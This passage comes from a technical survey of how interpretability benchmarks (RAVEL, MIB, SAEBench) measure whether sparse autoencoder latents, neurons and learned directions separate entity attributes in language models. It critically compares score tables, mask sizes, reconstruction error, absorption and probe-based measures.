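Suppose m is 0.5 for one feature and −0.5 for another. At a temperature of 1, their switches are 0.62 and 0.38, so each feature's value is a blend of its values on the two inputs. At 0.1 the switches are 0.993 and 0.007, and at 0.01 they are indistinguishable from 1 and 0. Researchers start with a high temperature, where small changes in m noticeably affect the answer, and gradually lower it until each switch settles near 0 or 1. Mueller and colleagues lower it from 1 to 0.01, and Karvonen and colleagues from 1 to 0.0001. Once the switches have settled, the mask uses only values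 that the features take on real inputs.

In their basic form, DBM and DAS train only on prompts that ask about the target attribute. That is a serious limitation. If the loss rewards "Japan" as the answer to the question about Paris's country and nothing else, then swapping everything is an excellent solution. Only a small k, or a penalty on the number of switched features, holds the method back. Huang and colleagues added such a penalty for DBM:

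loss = CE(output after the swap, counterfactual value) + λ‖m‖₁

They also introduced multitask versions, MDBM and MDAS, which add a term for each of the other attributes:

loss = CE(output on target prompts, counterfactual value) + average over other attributes of CE(output on their prompts, base value)

The two parts of the loss correspond to the cause and isolation scores. A feature that encodes both the country and the language now reduces one part and increases the other, so training has to balance the two.

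Papers use these names inconsistently. Mueller and colleagues write DAS and DBM without the M, but their loss compares the language model's answer with the causal model's on every training pair. When those pairs include questions about other attributes, the expected answer is often the unchanged one, so the loss also rewards isolation. In this respect, MIB's DAS is closer to MDAS than to the DAS in the RAVEL experiments. Karvonen and colleagues use the name MDBM and train each mask on 7,000 examples. The answer should change in half of them and stay the same in the other half.

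### The part of the vector an autoencoder can't copy

For a sparse autoencoder, the swap starts from the latents f_b and f_c. Applying a finished mask m, whose entries are now 0 or 1, gives the edited latents f_b + m∘(f_c − f_b). The decoder turns them into

x̂_b + W_D(m∘(f_c − f_b))

where x̂_b is the autoencoder's copy of the base vector. If e_b = h_b − x̂_b is the reconstruction error, the researcher can add it back, and since x̂_b + e_b = h_b, the edited vector becomes

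h′ = h_b + W_D(m∘(f_c − f_b))

In this version the swap adds a correction to the original vector, so an empty mask leaves the model unchanged. But the formula omits the counterfactual input's error, e_c. If the autoencoder fails to reconstruct part of the information that Tokyo is in Japan, no mask can transfer that part. The corresponding part for Paris stays in place because it is in e_b. Even a mask that swaps every latent gives h_c − e_c + e_b, which is the Tokyo vector with Tokyo's error replaced by Paris's.

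An example shows the effect of keeping or dropping the error. Suppose that one direction encodes the country, with −2 for France and 2 for Japan, and another encodes the language, with −2 for French and 2 for Japanese. The autoencoder's copy contains only three quarters of each value, so it records the countries as −1.5 and 1.5. A perfect mask swaps the country latents and no others:

| Treatment of the base error | Country (should be 2) | Language (should be −2) |
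|---|---|---|
| Kept | −2 + 3 = 1 | −2 |
| Dropped | 1.5 | −1.5 |

Keeping the reconstruction error preserves the information about language exactly, but it also leaves some information about France in the representation of the country. Dropping the error removes those traces of France but weakens the information about language.

Mueller and colleagues keep the error in MIB because the benchmark requires featurizers to be invertible, and a featurizer that loses part of the vector is not. Karvonen and colleagues drop it in SAEBench's RAVEL test because they found that keeping it lowered the cause score and often lowered the disentanglement score by about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the example, the base error would preserve some information about the old country, which suggests why the scores fell. Karvonen and colleagues do keep the error in two of SAEBench's other measures, so that a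 large error can't interfere with the effect of editing the latents.

MIB's choice favors isolation. It also makes the comparison with neurons and DAS fairer in one respect, since an autoencoder is not generally penalized for being an imperfect copy. However, an autoencoder that copies very little would make every swap weak, and its score would drift toward 50, the score of a method that does nothing. SAEBench's choice favors the cause score and penalizes the autoencoder for everything its copy loses, including information about other attributes. But part of an apparent success may come from deleting the old country along with the error, rather than from the selected latents. A difference of two points is small, but it matters when two autoencoders have similar scores, and it is one reason not to compare an autoencoder's RAVEL score in one suite with its score in the other.

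### The first ranking, on Llama2-7B

The original RAVEL experiments matter now mainly because they produced the ranking of methods that later benchmarks were designed to check. For each method, Huang and colleagues tried the hidden vector at the last token of the entity's name in every layer and reported the best score. The table gives each method's average score over all five entity types, for unfamiliar entities and for unfamiliar prompts, and its two component scores for unfamiliar cities.

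| Method | All types, new entities | All types, new prompts | Cities: cause | Cities: isolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDAS | 60.1 | 65.6 | 57.1 | 89.8 |
| DAS | 56.5 | 57.3 | 73.0 | 51.3 |
| MDBM on neurons | 53.7 | 53.9 | 59.9 | 63.8 |
| DBM on neurons | 52.2 | 49.8 | 61.0 | 52.6 |
| Adversarial probe | 48.8 | 50.9 | 46.2 | 51.6 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 48.6 | 46.8 | 23.7 | 81.9 |
| PCA | 39.5 | 39.1 | 42.2 | 35.2 |

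Doing nothing would score about 47 to 49 here, so the autoencoder and the adversarial probe achieved almost nothing on new entities. Even MDAS scores only about twelve points above doing nothing. In the city columns, multitask training makes MDAS change the target attribute less often than DAS does (57% of cases instead of 73%) but leave the other attributes alone more often (90% instead of 51%).

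DAS and the adversarial probe make the same edit and differ only in training, so comparing them best isolates the effect of training. DAS, which learns from how the model's output changes after swaps, scored almost eight points higher on new entities. PCA scored close to the 40.5 of a whole-vector swap, probably for a similar reason. The classifier mostly picked the leading components, and for most attributes the best score came from swapping as many components as the settings allowed.

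The autoencoder's city average combines two different failures. When the target was the language, swapping the selected latents changed it in only 5% of cases and left the other attributes intact in 92%. When the target was the country, the swap succeeded in 70% of cases but preserved the other attributes in only 40%. The classifier had evidently selected latents with little influence for language and latents with too much for country.

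This is weak evidence against autoencoders in general. Huang and colleagues trained theirs on 100,000 Wikipedia sentences per type of entity, or about six for each of the 16,384 latents, using the hidden vector at the place where they would later intervene. The autoencoders in SAEBench learned from 500 million tokens. The latents were also at a disadvantage in selection, because a classifier chose which ones to swap, while the neurons were chosen by a mask trained on swaps. The results therefore don't show whether the latents were worse than neurons or the classifier picked the wrong latents.

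In the experiments, country and language were hard to separate, as were latitude and longitude, while language and continent could be separated. The same pairs were difficult for all five supervised methods despite their different training objectives, which suggests that the cause lies in Llama2-7B. But all five methods look for neurons or straight directions, so the pairs may still be separable in some other way. The layer also mattered, as features that MDAS found in early layers failed on unfamiliar cities. The isolation score for country rose from 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16, where separation was best.

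### Neurons and latents under the same mask

Chaudhary and Geiger (2024), in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, removed the unequal selection by using the same kind of mask for neurons, DAS directions and the latents of four public autoencoders. They trained each mask on pairs that should change and pairs that should not. Karvonen and colleagues later adopted this procedure for SAEBench in place of the classifier.

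GPT-2 Small is an old and weak model, so each prompt included five worked examples. After Chaudhary and Geiger removed cities that the model didn't know or that spanned several tokens, 40 cities remained. These give 1,600 ordered pairs for each of two targets: changing the country while keeping the continent, and the reverse. The disentanglement scores at two layers were as follows:

| Features | Layer 1: country | Layer 1: continent | Layer 5: country | Layer 5: continent |
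|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 94 | 96 | 94 | 96 |
| OpenAI autoencoder | 73 | 73 | 70 | 70 |
| Neurons | 71 | 72 | 73 | 72 |
| Apollo autoencoder, extra downstream loss | 59 | 57 | 44 | 40 |
| Apollo autoencoder | 54 | 52 | 44 | 39 |
| Bloom autoencoder | 43 | 45 | 64 | 62 |

The OpenAI autoencoder, which keeps only a fixed number of its strongest latents on each token, roughly matched the neurons, and the other three autoencoders did worse. Chaudhary and Geiger point out that DAS found separate linear subspaces for the two attributes, so the language model did not cause the autoencoders' lower scores, and an autoencoder whose latents spanned those subspaces could have scored as well as DAS.

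Some of the autoencoders' poor results came from inaccurate reconstructions. When Chaudhary and Geiger replaced the layer-1 vector with the Bloom autoencoder's reconstruction and changed nothing else, GPT-2 Small answered only about half of the questions correctly. With the OpenAI autoencoder's reconstruction, it answered 95% correctly. The results for one of the Apollo autoencoders are hard to reconcile. With its layer-1 reconstruction, the model kept at most 1% of its correct answers, yet swapping its latents produced the right new country 86% of the time.

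The neuron baseline's score of 72 is also less impressive than it looks. At layer 1, when the target was the country, the mask swapped most of the neurons (89%). The country changed correctly in 96% of cases, but the continent stayed the same in only 46%. When the target was the continent, the mask swapped only 12% of the neurons. The country stayed the same in 97% of cases, but the continent changed correctly in only 48%.

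These results are close to what one would get without separating the attributes. If 46% of the pairs are of cities on the same continent, which is plausible for 40 well-known cities, a whole-vector swap would score 100 for the country and 46 for the continent, an average of 73. Leaving the vector unchanged when the target is the continent would also average 73. The neurons and the OpenAI autoencoder may therefore both be barely separating the attributes, in which case their tie would be weak evidence about which of them matches concepts better. DAS clearly separated the attributes, since it got the continent right in more than 90% of cases for either target.

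DAS's lead may still be somewhat inflated. Chaudhary and Geiger split the pairs at random, so the same 40 cities appear in both training and testing. They did this to give the autoencoders the best possible chance, but it also helps DAS, which has many more adjustable parameters than a mask and can fit particular cities.

### How many latents a good score may use

A high disentanglement score seems to confirm that an autoencoder's latents match concepts, but whether it does depends on how many latents the mask switched on. Most of these experiments put no price on that number:

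| Experiment | Penalty on the size of the mask |
|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, DBM | Yes, with a coefficient of about 0.001 |
| Huang and colleagues, MDBM | Usually none, because none worked better |
| Chaudhary and Geiger | None in the loss |
| Mueller and colleagues, MIB | None |
| Karvonen and colleagues, SAEBench | None among the listed settings |

Without a penalty, a score of 90 could come from one latent or from a thousand. Such a score shows that the autoencoder's dictionary can be divided into a part that changes the country and a part that can be left alone. This finding is weaker than the claim that one latent holds one concept.

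In multitask training, the isolation term discourages selecting features that disturb other attributes, but not features that do nothing, or a hundred latents that each carry a little information about the country. Huang and colleagues are therefore only partly right that a penalty is unnecessary because the objective already encourages the method to select as few dimensions as possible. On GPT-2 Small, for example, DAS swapped 76% of its directions at layer 1 to score 94 for the country.

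For autoencoders, the share of all latents that a mask swaps can be misleading, because swapping one zero for another has no effect. When the target was the country, the mask for the OpenAI autoencoder at layer 1 swapped about 1.5% of the dictionary, but almost 98% of the dictionary was inactive. The mask swapped roughly seven in ten of the active latents.

A mask can be large even when the autoencoder works well. Each latent is either off or active to some degree, so an autoencoder is more likely to have one latent for Japan and another for France than a single latent whose strength encodes the country. A mask for the variable "country" would then need well over a hundred latents to cover RAVEL's 158 countries, even if each latent matched its country perfectly. It is reasonable to expect a few latents per value, and testing this requires counting the active latents that the mask swaps on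 a single pair.

A small mask would also be ambiguous. Karvonen and colleagues note that changing a few latents can be enough to alter a model's behavior even when many others represent the same concept. A mask that selects three latents might therefore cover the whole variable or only its most influential part.

Researchers could resolve much of this by reporting scores at several mask sizes, for example with at most 1, 10 and 100 active latents swapped per pair. Huang and colleagues similarly varied the share of swapped dimensions from about 1% to about 50%, and larger selections generally raised the cause score and lowered the isolation score. MDAS did well with 4% of the dimensions, but in Llama2-7B that is more than 160 directions for a single attribute.

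## Testing autoencoder variants on entity attributes in SAEBench

In SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues compared seven autoencoder designs, keeping the language model, the training text and the mask the same. Such a comparison is easier to make fair than one between neurons, latents and learned directions, which differ in many ways.

### How SAEBench runs the test

Karvonen and colleagues use two of RAVEL's five types of entity and three attributes of each: country, continent and language for cities, and country of birth, field and gender for Nobel laureates. They first run the language model on all the prompts, then keep the 500 entities and 90 prompt templates that it completes most accurately. For each attribute, they train a multitask mask on 7,000 examples in two passes and score it on 3,000 others. Each swap edits only the last token of the entity's name and omits the reconstruction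 error.

With 10,000 examples drawn from 500 entities, each entity appears about 20 times. Unless Karvonen and colleagues also split the entities between training and testing, most of the test cities will have appeared in training. That would make the test easier than RAVEL's Entity setting, in which every test city is new.

The average over six attributes hides a large difference between cities and laureates. Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, ran SAEBench's test on an autoencoder from Gemma Scope, Google's public collection for its Gemma 2 models. The language model was a copy of Gemma-2-2B from which they had removed half of the weights. They give the score for each attribute:

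| Attribute | Cause | Isolation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| City: country | 71 | 46 | 58 |
| City: continent | 39 | 81 | 60 |
| City: language | 60 | 54 | 57 |
| Laureate: country of birth | 65 | 93 | 79 |
| Laureate: field | 80 | 95 | 87 |
| Laureate: gender | 61 | 95 | 78 |

The overall average is 70, but cities average only 58, close to the floor of 50. When the mask targeted a city's country, the other attributes stayed unchanged in fewer than half of the cases. This is unsurprising because a city's three attributes are closely connected, whereas a laureate's field is only loosely related to gender or birthplace.

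The figures for gender also suggest that 50 is a reasonable floor here. Fewer than one laureate in ten is a woman, so if the pairs were random, a mask that changed nothing would have a cause score above 80. A cause score of 61 suggests that most of SAEBench's pairs differ in gender.

RAVEL is the slowest of SAEBench's eight measures. After 45 minutes of setup, it takes about 45 minutes to test each autoencoder with 16,000 latents on a consumer graphics card. Testing 200 such autoencoders on one card would take about six days.

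To see how well a supervised method can do, Karvonen and colleagues combined MDAS and MDBM by training a rotation of the hidden vector and a mask over the rotated dimensions. This skyline scored 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. Gemma-2-2B's hidden vectors have 2,304 dimensions, so a full rotation has about 5.3 million adjustable entries, while a mask on SAEBench's largest dictionaries has about 65,000. The researchers also trained the skyline for ten passes through the data instead of two, so some of the gap between an autoencoder's score and 0.87 may come from the extra training.

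SAEBench also includes a baseline without sparsity that replaces latents with principal components computed from 200 million hidden vectors. The 2,304 components reproduce every vector exactly, but nearly all are active on every token.

### Seven ways to keep a dictionary sparse

Karvonen and colleagues trained their 200-odd autoencoders on the residual stream of Gemma-2-2B at layer 12 and of Pythia-160M, a much smaller model, at layer 8. Each autoencoder has about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents. For each width and design, they aimed for six values of L0 between 20 and 640, though some designs can't hit a target exactly and the actual values reach about 1,000. They trained every autoencoder on the same 500 million tokens in the same order.

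The standard ReLU design penalizes the sum of the activations. SAEBench uses a newer version that multiplies each activation in the penalty by the length of its latent's decoder column. Shrinking the activation and lengthening the column by the same factor then leaves the penalty unchanged, so training no longer has to fix the columns' length. The penalty still pushes every active latent toward zero, so the autoencoder systematically underestimates how strongly features are present, which researchers call shrinkage. The P-anneal design raises each activation in the penalty to a power p and lowers p during training, which brings the penalty closer to a count of active latents.

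TopK autoencoders need no penalty, because they keep the K largest activations on each token and set the rest to zero. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch of tokens, so a complicated token can use more than K latents and a simple one fewer.

JumpReLU gives each latent its own threshold. Activations below the threshold become zero and those above it pass through unchanged, which avoids shrinkage. Training adjusts the thresholds to control the average number of active latents. Gated autoencoders calculate separately whether a latent is active and how strongly, and training penalizes only the first calculation.

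Matryoshka autoencoders take their name from Russian nesting dolls. They order the dictionary and require the early part of it to work without the rest:

loss = ‖x − x̂(m₁)‖² + ‖x − x̂(m₂)‖² + … + ‖x − x̂(m_K)‖²

Here x̂(m) is the reconstruction from the first m latents. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, used five levels. Their autoencoder had to reconstruct the hidden vector separately from its first 512, 1,536, 3,584 and 7,680 latents, and from all 16,384. SAEBench's Matryoshka autoencoders enforce sparsity with BatchTopK, so comparing them with plain BatchTopK autoencoders isolates the effect of nesting.

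### The ranking at equal sparsity

Karvonen and colleagues found that Matryoshka autoencoders had the best RAVEL scores and ReLU autoencoders the worst on Gemma-2-2B, with 65,000 latents and an L0 between 40 and 200. The other five designs were often hard to tell apart on SAEBench's measures. Above an L0 of 200, Matryoshka was often no better than the rest, and its advantages may shrink or disappear in smaller dictionaries.

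Karvonen and colleagues plot these scores as curves. Ghosh and colleagues give exact numbers for four of the designs, which they retrained with SAEBench's settings on a different collection of web text and tested at the same layer of Gemma-2-2B. After the full 500 million tokens, the scores were as follows:

| Design | 16k latents, L0 about 80 | 16k latents, L0 about 160 | 65k latents, L0 about 80 | 65k latents, L0 about 160 |
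|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | 56.0 | 61.0 | 60.7 | 62.4 |
| BatchTopK | 57.3 | 61.9 | 58.4 | 61.9 |
| JumpReLU | 57.2 | 60.4 | 58.2 | 63.0 |
| ReLU | 48.4 | 52.1 | 57.3 (L0 107) | 58.0 (L0 220) |

ReLU comes last in every column, even at the larger width, where it has a higher L0 than its competitors. Matryoshka leads in only one column, by 2.3 points. That lead is small, since the BatchTopK autoencoder's score in the first column ranged from 54.0 to 57.8, with no steady trend, when Ghosh and colleagues retrained it on smaller amounts of data. SAEBench's evidence for a Matryoshka lead is stronger if the lead holds at several sparsities in a row, but these numbers suggest that it is small and depends on a large dictionary.

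All the designs score far below the skyline. The best score in the table, 63.0, covers about a third of the distance from 50 to the skyline's 87. One ReLU autoencoder scores below 50. This can happen because SAEBench drops the reconstruction error, so an imperfect reconstruction can disturb the model's answers even if the mask swaps nothing.

Scores from different studies vary more than scores for different designs. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) reports 70.6 for a JumpReLU autoencoder from Gemma Scope with 65,000 latents, at the same layer of the same model. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports an average of 71.7 over five training runs for one of its configurations. Its autoencoders were trained on whitened hidden vectors, meaning vectors rescaled so that they vary equally in every direction. Google trained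 the Gemma Scope autoencoders for much longer than SAEBench's, but the whitened ones were trained on only 50 million tokens, so training time alone can't explain these higher scores. Researchers should therefore compare a new design with others that they trained and tested themselves in the same way.

The ranking also applies only to Gemma. Ghosh and colleagues list RAVEL scores for ReLU autoencoders on Pythia-160M, all within about a point of the floor of 50 regardless of sparsity. But they state that SAEBench's RAVEL test supports only Gemma models, so these scores are not evidence about the autoencoders.

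### Why less sparse autoencoders score higher

RAVEL scores generally rise with L0, and Karvonen and colleagues were surprised to find that the test favors values above 400. Most researchers use autoencoders with an L0 between 20 and 200, where earlier work had found the latents easiest to interpret. The ReLU autoencoders that Ghosh and colleagues trained cover a wide range:

| 16k latents: L0 | RAVEL | 65k latents: L0 | RAVEL |
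|---|---|---|---|
| 84 | 48.4 | 107 | 57.3 |
| 163 | 52.1 | 220 | 58.0 |
| 271 | 55.4 | 378 | 59.4 |
| 564 | 59.4 | 804 | 64.6 |
| 914 | 63.7 | 1,332 | 64.2 |
| 1,290 | 64.1 | 1,924 | 68.3 |

ReLU autoencoders score worse at equal sparsity, but the least sparse one scores higher than every Matryoshka, BatchTopK and JumpReLU autoencoder in the earlier table. Those three designs had an L0 of at most about 170, so they might have scored just as well with more active latents. Ranking designs by their best score at any sparsity would mostly reflect how far each researcher was willing to raise L0.

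Karvonen and colleagues suggest that strong sparsity forces an autoencoder to represent several concepts with each active latent. If only 20 latents can be active on "Paris", one of them may have to represent France, French and Europe, in which case no mask can separate those concepts. With 400 active latents, each concept could have its own latent.

Better reconstruction could also explain the trend. A less sparse autoencoder makes a better copy of the hidden vector, and SAEBench's version of the test penalizes bad copies. One measure of the copy's quality is loss recovered:

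loss recovered = (H* − H₀) / (H − H₀)

H is the language model's prediction error with the original vector, H* its error with the autoencoder's copy, and H₀ its error when the vector is all zeros. A perfect copy gives 1. Grouping the results of Ghosh and colleagues by loss recovered instead of L0 changes the ranking:

| Loss recovered | Design and width | L0 | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.984 | ReLU, 16k | 271 | 55.4 |
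| 0.985 | Matryoshka, 16k | 80 | 56.0 |
| 0.987 | BatchTopK, 16k | 80 | 57.3 |
| 0.987 | ReLU, 65k | 220 | 58.0 |
| 0.987 | Matryoshka, 65k | 80 | 60.7 |
| 0.992 | BatchTopK, 65k | 162 | 61.9 |
| 0.992 | Matryoshka, 65k | 160 | 62.4 |
| 0.992 | JumpReLU, 65k | 167 | 63.0 |
| 0.992 | ReLU, 65k | 804 | 64.6 |

At equal reconstruction, ReLU no longer trails. It may rank low at equal sparsity mostly because it needs more active latents to reconstruct its input equally well. Only the large Matryoshka autoencoder at an L0 of 80 has a score that stands out for its level of reconstruction, which fits SAEBench's claim about where that design has an advantage.

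We can't tell from these figures which explanation is right, because L0 and reconstruction rise together. Repeating the test at several sparsities with the reconstruction error added back would help. If autoencoders with high L0 still did better, poor reconstruction could not be the main cause.

A less favorable explanation is also possible, because SAEBench apparently doesn't penalize the size of the mask. With a higher L0, the mask can include more active latents. With 1,924 active latents, it has almost as many directions available as the vector's 2,304 dimensions, and it could combine them to represent "country" even if hardly any single latent stands for a country.

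### Splitting, absorption and nested dictionaries

Feature splitting happens when a larger dictionary divides one latent into several more specific ones. A small dictionary might have one latent for cities in France, while a larger one might have separate latents for Paris, French ports and small French towns. Each of these latents is valid, but someone looking for "France" has to find them all.

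Absorption is harder to notice. It can occur whenever one concept implies another, as being in India implies being in Asia. Suppose the hidden vector for an Indian city is the sum of an Asia direction and an India direction, each of length one and perpendicular to the other. If the autoencoder has a latent for each, both are active with strength 1, and the sparsity loss is 2. A single latent that points along the sum of the two directions could reproduce the same vector with strength √2:

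two latents: 1 + 1 = 2

one combined latent: √2 ≈ 1.41

Training favors the combined latent because the reconstruction is equally good and the penalty is lower. The autoencoder still needs an Asia latent for other countries, but that latent no longer fires on Indian cities. A researcher who inspected it on examples from China and Japan might reasonably label it "Asia" and miss the exception.

In the RAVEL test, absorption should make it hard to separate a city's country from its continent. To change an Indian city's continent but keep its country, the mask would need to switch off "Asia". But the only latent that holds this information also holds "India", so either the continent stays the same or the country changes too.

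SAEBench measures absorption with first letters rather than geography, because every English word has an unambiguous first letter. Karvonen and colleagues train a probe for each letter and find the latents that best predict it. They accept more than one main latent if each additional one clearly improves the prediction, so that splitting doesn't count as absorption. On words where the main latents don't fully account for the letter, they calculate how much of it other latents supply:

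absorption = (contribution of other latents) / (contribution of other latents + contribution of main latents)

A latent's contribution is its activation times the overlap between its decoder direction and the probe's direction. If the main latents contribute 1 on a word and other latents contribute 3, the absorption on that word is 0.75. The score is the average absorption over all words the probe classifies correctly.

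This measure once gave a misleading ranking. In the first version of SAEBench, from December 2024, ReLU autoencoders had less absorption than newer designs. After improving the training, Karvonen and colleagues found that ReLU autoencoders had the most. They think the earlier ones looked good because many of their latents had died, meaning they never fired.

A nested dictionary should discourage absorption. Suppose the Asia latent is among the first 512 latents of a Matryoshka autoencoder and the India latent comes later. If the Asia latent stays off for Indian cities, the reconstruction from the first 512 latents lacks the information that they are in Asia. The India latent can't supply it, because that reconstruction uses only the first 512. Training therefore favors keeping the Asia latent on, even though this means one more active latent. Nesting also discourages splitting, since 512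 latents are too few to have one for each town. However, absorption can still occur between two latents at the same level, and forcing the early latents to be general makes the full reconstruction slightly worse.

Google has since adopted the Matryoshka approach in Gemma Scope 2, a collection of autoencoders for Gemma 3 models with up to 27 billion parameters. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) describes them as JumpReLU autoencoders with an added Matryoshka loss.

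### What happens as the dictionary grows

Karvonen and colleagues conclude that only the Matryoshka design gets better at separating features as the dictionary grows. They mainly cite absorption and spurious correlation removal (SCR), which measures how well deleting a fixed number of latents frees a classifier from an unwanted association. Absorption got worse in larger dictionaries for every design, though only slightly for Matryoshka. SCR scores fell for most other designs but generally rose for Matryoshka. Both measures also worsened with size in Gemma Scope dictionaries with up to a million latents.

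The results of Ghosh and colleagues make it possible to check whether RAVEL follows the same pattern. Each entry gives the value for 16,000 latents and then for 65,000, at an L0 of about 80:

| Design | Absorption | SCR | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | 1% → 2% | 0.459 → 0.433 | 56.0 → 60.7 |
| BatchTopK | 9% → 25% | 0.354 → 0.261 | 57.3 → 58.4 |
| JumpReLU | 14% → 27% | 0.325 → 0.255 | 57.2 → 58.2 |
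| ReLU (L0 84 → 107) | 27% → 52% | 0.207 → 0.146 | 48.4 → 57.3 |

With the larger dictionary, absorption and SCR got worse for all four designs, but RAVEL improved for all four. At an L0 of about 160, BatchTopK's RAVEL score stayed the same and the other two sparse designs gained between one and three points. At the lower L0, Matryoshka gained more than BatchTopK or JumpReLU.

The likely reason is that if a wider dictionary splits "France" into ten latents, RAVEL's mask can swap all ten at no cost. SCR deletes only 20 latents in this comparison, so a concept that has split into many pieces escapes it. Karvonen and colleagues considered whether this fixed limit explained the decline in SCR, and report that designs without nesting still got worse when they varied the limit from 5 to 500. (A caption to the same results says that ReLU improved.)

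The table also suggests that absorption has little influence on the RAVEL score. With 65,000 latents, the BatchTopK autoencoder absorbs more than ten times as much as the Matryoshka one but scores only 2.3 points lower. One of the two ReLU autoencoders absorbs nearly twice as much as the other but scores nine points higher. Absorption is measured on first letters, which may be a poor guide to how an autoencoder treats countries and continents. The mask may also compensate for absorption by swapping many specific latents, in which case RAVEL can't detect a defect that matters a great deal to someone interpreting a single latent.

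### Using the score to compare training methods

Later studies have used SAEBench's test to ask whether a different way of training produces better latents. In *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025), Karvonen examined a change to the loss. Ordinary training rewards an accurate copy of the hidden vector, but small errors in some directions may affect the language model far more than large errors in others. End-to-end training therefore also compares the model's predictions before and after the copy replaces the vector:

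loss = ½ (‖x − x̂‖² + α · KL)

KL measures how much the predicted probabilities for the next token change, and α rescales it to the same size as the reconstruction loss. Training with this combined loss takes roughly four times the computation. Karvonen found that using it for only the last 25 million training tokens improves the model's predictions by a similar amount.

Fine-tuning SAEBench's autoencoders in this way for 15 million tokens substantially raised the RAVEL scores of ReLU autoencoders and slightly lowered those of TopK ones. Karvonen suggests that the ReLU autoencoders had more room to improve because of their poorer reconstructions and shrinkage. Autoencoders trained with the combined loss throughout scored notably lower on RAVEL, although the language model predicted text about equally well with their reconstructions.

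That last result is the best evidence that RAVEL measures more than reconstruction quality. Karvonen suspects that some of the drop in SAEBench scores comes from training on consecutive tokens of a text, which the combined loss requires, instead of shuffled ones. But the autoencoders he trained on reconstruction alone for this comparison saw the same data in the same order. He also suggests that end-to-end training may find features closer to what the model uses, and that these may be more entangled than the concepts researchers test for.

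Gupte and colleagues tested whether a compressed language model needs new autoencoders. On their compressed copy of Gemma-2-2B, the original Gemma Scope autoencoder averaged 69.9. Removing a quarter of the autoencoder's weights changed its average to 70.3, and removing half lowered it to 68.2. An autoencoder trained from scratch on the compressed model scored 67.3. They conclude that retraining is unnecessary.

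But the comparison with the retrained autoencoder is unfair. Its L0 was about 4,660, against 82 to 89 for the others, so it had twice as many active latents as the hidden vector has dimensions and was not sparse in any useful sense. A high L0 also doesn't help everywhere. The retrained autoencoder scored higher than the original on cities (63 versus 58) but lower on laureates (71 versus 81). When Gupte and colleagues repeated the test on the output of one of the layer's components instead of the residual stream, the retrained autoencoder averaged only 36 with a similarly high L0, while the original averaged 61.

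Ghosh and colleagues trained autoencoders on hidden vectors from 5, 25, 50 and 500 million tokens, with the same number of training steps each time, and found that more data did not consistently improve RAVEL scores. The BatchTopK autoencoder with 16,000 latents and an L0 of 80 scored 55.5 with 5 million tokens and 57.3 with 500 million. Autoencoders trained on random samples of vectors generally scored better than those trained on vectors chosen to be as different from each other as possible.

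They then checked whether the autoencoders had learned the same latents. They paired each latent of a smaller run with one from the 500-million-token run and counted the pair as a match only if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 for both the encoder and the decoder directions. For BatchTopK, 29% of latents matched after 50 million tokens, but only 2% after 5 million. Two autoencoders with almost no latents in common can therefore get nearly the same RAVEL score. At most one of them can contain the model's own features, latent for latent, and a researcher can't tell from the score which one, if either, does.

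## Measuring concept features with probes

RAVEL's mask can combine any number of latents, but SAEBench includes three other tests that fix the number in advance. These tests also replace the language model's answers with probe predictions, which makes them fast. After some setup, each takes Karvonen and colleagues two to six minutes per autoencoder, far less than RAVEL. However, they measure what a probe can predict from an autoencoder's output, not what the language model does with it.

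### Finding a concept in one latent

k-sparse probing measures how well a few latents can detect a concept. Karvonen and colleagues use 35 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognizing a person's profession from a biography, the sentiment of a product review or the programming language of a file. Each task has 4,000 training texts and 1,000 test texts.

1. Average each latent's activation over all tokens of a text.
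2. Compare these averages between texts that have the concept and texts that don't, and keep the k latents with the largest difference.
3. Train a probe on those k numbers alone and measure its accuracy on the test texts.

The number k is 1, 2 or 5. The main results use k = 1, since a concept is easiest for a person to find if one latent represents it.

For comparison, Karvonen and colleagues ran the same procedure on single dimensions of the residual stream. These scored 0.65 at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, and every autoencoder clearly did better. The best single latent therefore matches these concepts more closely than the best single dimension does.

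The test barely distinguishes between autoencoder designs because the scores are noisy and close together. Matryoshka autoencoders score at or near the top in the usual range of L0. But the best scores for a single latent come from ReLU autoencoders with 65,000 latents and an L0 above 200, even though ReLU does worse than the other designs on most of SAEBench's measures.

### Deleting a concept from a biased classifier

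Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a classifier that has learned a spurious correlation. Karvonen and colleagues train a probe to tell professors from nurses, using texts in which every professor is a man and every nurse is a woman. The probe therefore relies partly on gender, and it makes many mistakes on a balanced set that also contains female professors and male nurses.

A second probe, trained to predict gender, serves to rank the latents by how much they contribute to its predictions. Karvonen and colleagues set the top latents to zero, usually 20 of them, and run the biased probe again on the balanced set. If the autoencoder keeps gender and profession in separate latents, the probe should now rely on profession and become more accurate:

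SCR = (A_after − A_before) / (A_ideal − A_before)

A_before and A_after are the biased probe's accuracies before and after the deletion, and A_ideal is the accuracy of a probe trained directly on the intended concept. If deletion raises the accuracy from 60% to 74% and A_ideal is 95%, the score is (74 − 60)/(95 − 60) = 0.4, so the deletion closes 40% of the gap between A_before and A_ideal. The test uses four pairs of professions and four pairs of product categories. For the products, the unwanted signal is whether the review is positive.

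SCR automates a method called SHIFT, in which a person looks at what each latent responds to and decides which to delete. Karvonen and colleagues report that the automatically chosen latents fit the target concepts well, as judged by people or a language model.

### Deleting one class at a time

SCR needs texts with two labels that can be made to coincide. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) needs only one set of classes, such as five professions. Karvonen and colleagues train one probe per class and find the latents that contribute most to each. They then delete the latents for one class and measure the accuracy of every probe. Let A_j be the accuracy of the probe for class j before any deletion, and A_ij its accuracy after deleting the latents for class i:

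TPP = mean over i = j of (A_j − A_ij) − mean over i ≠ j of (A_j − A_ij)

The first term is the average loss of accuracy for the targeted probes, and the second is the average loss for all the others. (Karvonen and colleagues print the differences the other way round, which would give a good autoencoder a negative score, although they treat higher scores as better.)

Suppose that three probes each have an accuracy of 95% and that deletion changes their accuracies as follows:

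| Latents deleted | Accountant probe | Architect probe | Attorney probe |
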